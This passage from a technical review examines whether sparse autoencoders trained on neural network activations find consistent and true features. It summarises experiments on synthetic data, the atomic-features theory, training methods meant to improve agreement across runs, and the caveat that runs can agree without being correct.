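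Multi-dimensional features violate the assumption that the data are sparse sums of a finite list of directions. No such list exists for a ring, for example. The true feature may then be a subspace, as in the synthetic model of Gerasimov and colleagues, and runs that return different axes within that subspace have still found the same feature.

### What SAEs find when the truth is known

Researchers can also generate data from features they chose themselves, which guarantees that a true set exists. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) ran an experiment that Lionel Levine's research agenda on superposition had specified in detail, and preregistered the definitions of success. The true features were 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, with about eight active at a time. Plascencia trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty in ten settings, with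 20 seeds each. In most settings, some features could fire only when a parent feature did. A run succeeded if every true feature had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

None of the 200 runs succeeded. Across all runs, only 0.42% of the true features had a matching latent, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. The median feature's best cosine similarity was between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting, compared with about 0.35 by chance. The share of latents active at once was 10 to 28 times the true share of active features.

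More training didn't help. In the setting with the highest median cosine, doubling the number of updates raised it from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia then trained 3,300 more SAEs over a wider range of settings with a standard optimizer, and none succeeded either, though a third of them had only 128 latents and so could not have succeeded.

The directions themselves didn't prevent recovery, since any 64 random directions in 64 dimensions are linearly independent and the spark condition therefore holds for up to 32 active features. The type of SAE probably matters more. In a much smaller test by Song and colleagues, with 16 features in 8 dimensions and SAEs of the correct width, TopK SAEs had an average matched cosine of 0.97 with the true directions, compared with 0.63 for L1 SAEs. Plascencia's result shows that an SAE can reconstruct almost perfectly and still miss a set of features that certainly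 exists. It doesn't show that SAEs in general fail, because Plascencia tested only plain L1 SAEs on a single draw of the 256 directions.

Even TopK SAEs disagree across runs when their width is wrong. When Song and colleagues gave them 80 latents for 800 true features, the latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.75 with the true features and 0.60 between runs. Unequal feature frequencies add to the disagreement, because a group of features twice as common as another gets about 2.5 times as many latents. A single SAE can therefore have too few latents for rare features and more than it needs for common ones, which leaves several good ways to represent the common ones.

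We should expect current SAEs to disagree with each other whether or not the network has a true set of features, so disagreement alone is weak evidence either way.

### Disagreement that a true set would predict

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* tries to get further by working out what pattern of disagreement a true set would produce. If an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, it should recover the most common ones and mix up the rest. Order the features from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the frequency of feature $i$. Under the paper's assumptions, an SAE of width $m$ with close to the lowest possible loss recovers every feature with

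$$p_i\;\ge\;C\sum_{j>m}p_j ,$$

where $C$ is a constant. The sum is the total frequency of the features that don't fit. Runs with different widths or data should then share their common features and differ on the rest.

The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall as $i^{-1.5}$, the guaranteed number of features grows with the cube root of the number of latents, so guaranteeing twice as many features takes eight times as many latents. In the paper's simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the guaranteed number.

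Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match at 0.7 or more in every one of the five wider SAEs. SAEs trained on different data shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the orthogonal directions of greatest variance, the median share was 1%. PCA is an easy baseline to beat because components with similar variance can rotate freely among themselves.

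The theory also predicts that general features lost to splitting return in wider SAEs. For texts starting with "a", the best latent's F1 fell at medium widths and recovered at larger ones. But the dip disappeared when the narrower SAEs could use as many active latents as the widest, so an overly tight sparsity limit may have caused it.

These results make a true set more plausible for common features. They provide much less evidence about rare ones, and about 30% of the directions at width 4,096 did not persist. They also don't show whether the features are the network's own units or regularities in text that any SAE would pick up.

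### Training for agreement

If the usual loss doesn't fully determine which latents an SAE learns, extra constraints should help. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires each decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, which keeps latents away from regions with no data. But in Brzozowski and Chung's comparison, an ordinary SAE was even more stable when its runs just started from the same directions.

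Ordered SAEs fix the order of the latents. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) use nested dropout, which repeatedly picks a random cutoff $\ell$ and reconstructs the input from the first $\ell$ latents alone. Early latents have to reconstruct the input without the later ones, so the most useful features should come first. Matryoshka SAEs similarly order a few nested groups of latents, but not the latents within each group.

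Wang and colleagues prove that, under the spark condition, the best possible ordered SAE recovers the true directions in order from most to least frequent. But the theorem assumes a dictionary that is already unique up to order. Matching methods ignore order, so any gain in their scores must come from how nested dropout changes training, not from the fixed order itself.

On artificial data with 100 features in 80 dimensions, ordered SAEs had an average matched cosine of 0.81 with the true directions, compared with 0.48 for ordinary TopK SAEs. Between seeds, the average was 0.66 for ordered SAEs and 0.57 for TopK SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, the first thousand or so of the ordered SAEs' 4,096 latents agreed better across seeds than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but agreement over the whole dictionary was lower.

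*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Because decoder directions are fixed at length one, the penalty affects only the encoder. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the strictly shared fraction of live latents rose from under 2% to about 35%. The success rate of steering the model with single latents rose from 6.3% to 13.0%.

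The penalty also killed about 90% of the latents. At $k=40$, 1,699 of 16,384 remained, so about 600 were shared, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty. This increase is much smaller than the percentages suggest. The paper suggests that the penalty may mostly select a better dictionary size, but it does not test this by comparing the result with an ordinary SAE of about 1,500 latents.

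*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "consistency" in a different sense, to mean that one run uses the same latent for the same feature on every input. To encourage this, it adds a penalty that pairs each latent with the one in the same dictionary whose decoder direction is most similar, then multiplies the squared cosine between the two directions by the sum of the two latents' norms. A latent's norm is the square root of its summed squared activations over a batch.

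ABSORPTION shows why this could work. An L1 penalty favours run B there. But with five L-words, one of them "lion", the norms add up to $\sqrt5+1\approx3.24$ in run A and $2+\sqrt2\approx3.41$ in run B, so penalising their sum favours run A. The cosine penalty strengthens this effect because it is zero for run A, whose directions are orthogonal.

On Gemma-2-2B, the penalty cut the absorption rate from 0.19 to 0.07 without hurting reconstruction. Matryoshka SAEs reached 0.04 but reconstructed slightly less well. Jin and colleagues averaged these rates over five seeds, but seeds with similar rates may still have learned different latents. Less absorption should remove one source of disagreement, though probably not the main one if Paulo and Belrose are right about absorption.

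### Agreement without truth

Even if one of these methods made all runs agree, they could agree on the wrong features. PCA always gives the same answer on the same data, as long as no two components have equal variance, but few people would call its components the network's features. A linear autoencoder with fewer units than dimensions finds the leading subspace but no particular axes within it. Rippel and colleagues showed in 2014 that adding nested dropout and requiring orthonormal directions makes every run return the PCA axes. The runs agree because the loss favors those axes, whether or not the network uses them.

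The penalty in C2R also biases which features a run finds, because it pushes similar decoder directions apart. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this could harm distinct features whose true directions are moderately similar. If it harmed them in the same way with every seed, the error would be reproducible.

The ordinary SAEs that Wang and colleagues trained on artificial data probably share such errors. SAEs with different seeds had a higher average cosine with each other (0.57) than with the true directions (0.48), so they must have shared something besides the true directions. By contrast, the ordered SAEs had a cosine of 0.66 with each other, which is what we would expect if each run had a cosine of 0.81 with the true directions and the errors were unrelated, since $0.81^2\approx0.66$.

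Song and colleagues accept the objection and say that consistent features can still give plausible but unfaithful explanations. They treat consistency as one test among several, and take low consistency as a sign that an SAE is unlikely to have found a well-defined set of true features. Their own test with 160 latents for 80 features is an exception, because those SAEs matched the true features well but agreed less with each other.

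Several controls limit how much of the agreement a shared bias could explain. Gerasimov and colleagues found few stable latents in a GPT-2 with random weights, so the SAE loss does not produce agreement whatever the activations. Li's SAEs trained on random vectors with the same covariance as real activations almost never produced a pair that passed the output test, so the directions of greatest variance do not explain the agreement on their own. Independent starting weights remove the most obvious shared cause. Agreement between SAEs with different losses would be even stronger evidence, because they would be less likely to share a bias.

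None of these controls would catch a bias towards combined features. If every run in COMPOSITION learned the nine combined latents, the runs would match, beat every baseline and pass the output test, even if the network represented colour and shape separately. To find the error, researchers would have to change only the colour in the network's activations and check whether its later layers respond to the change in the same way for every shape.
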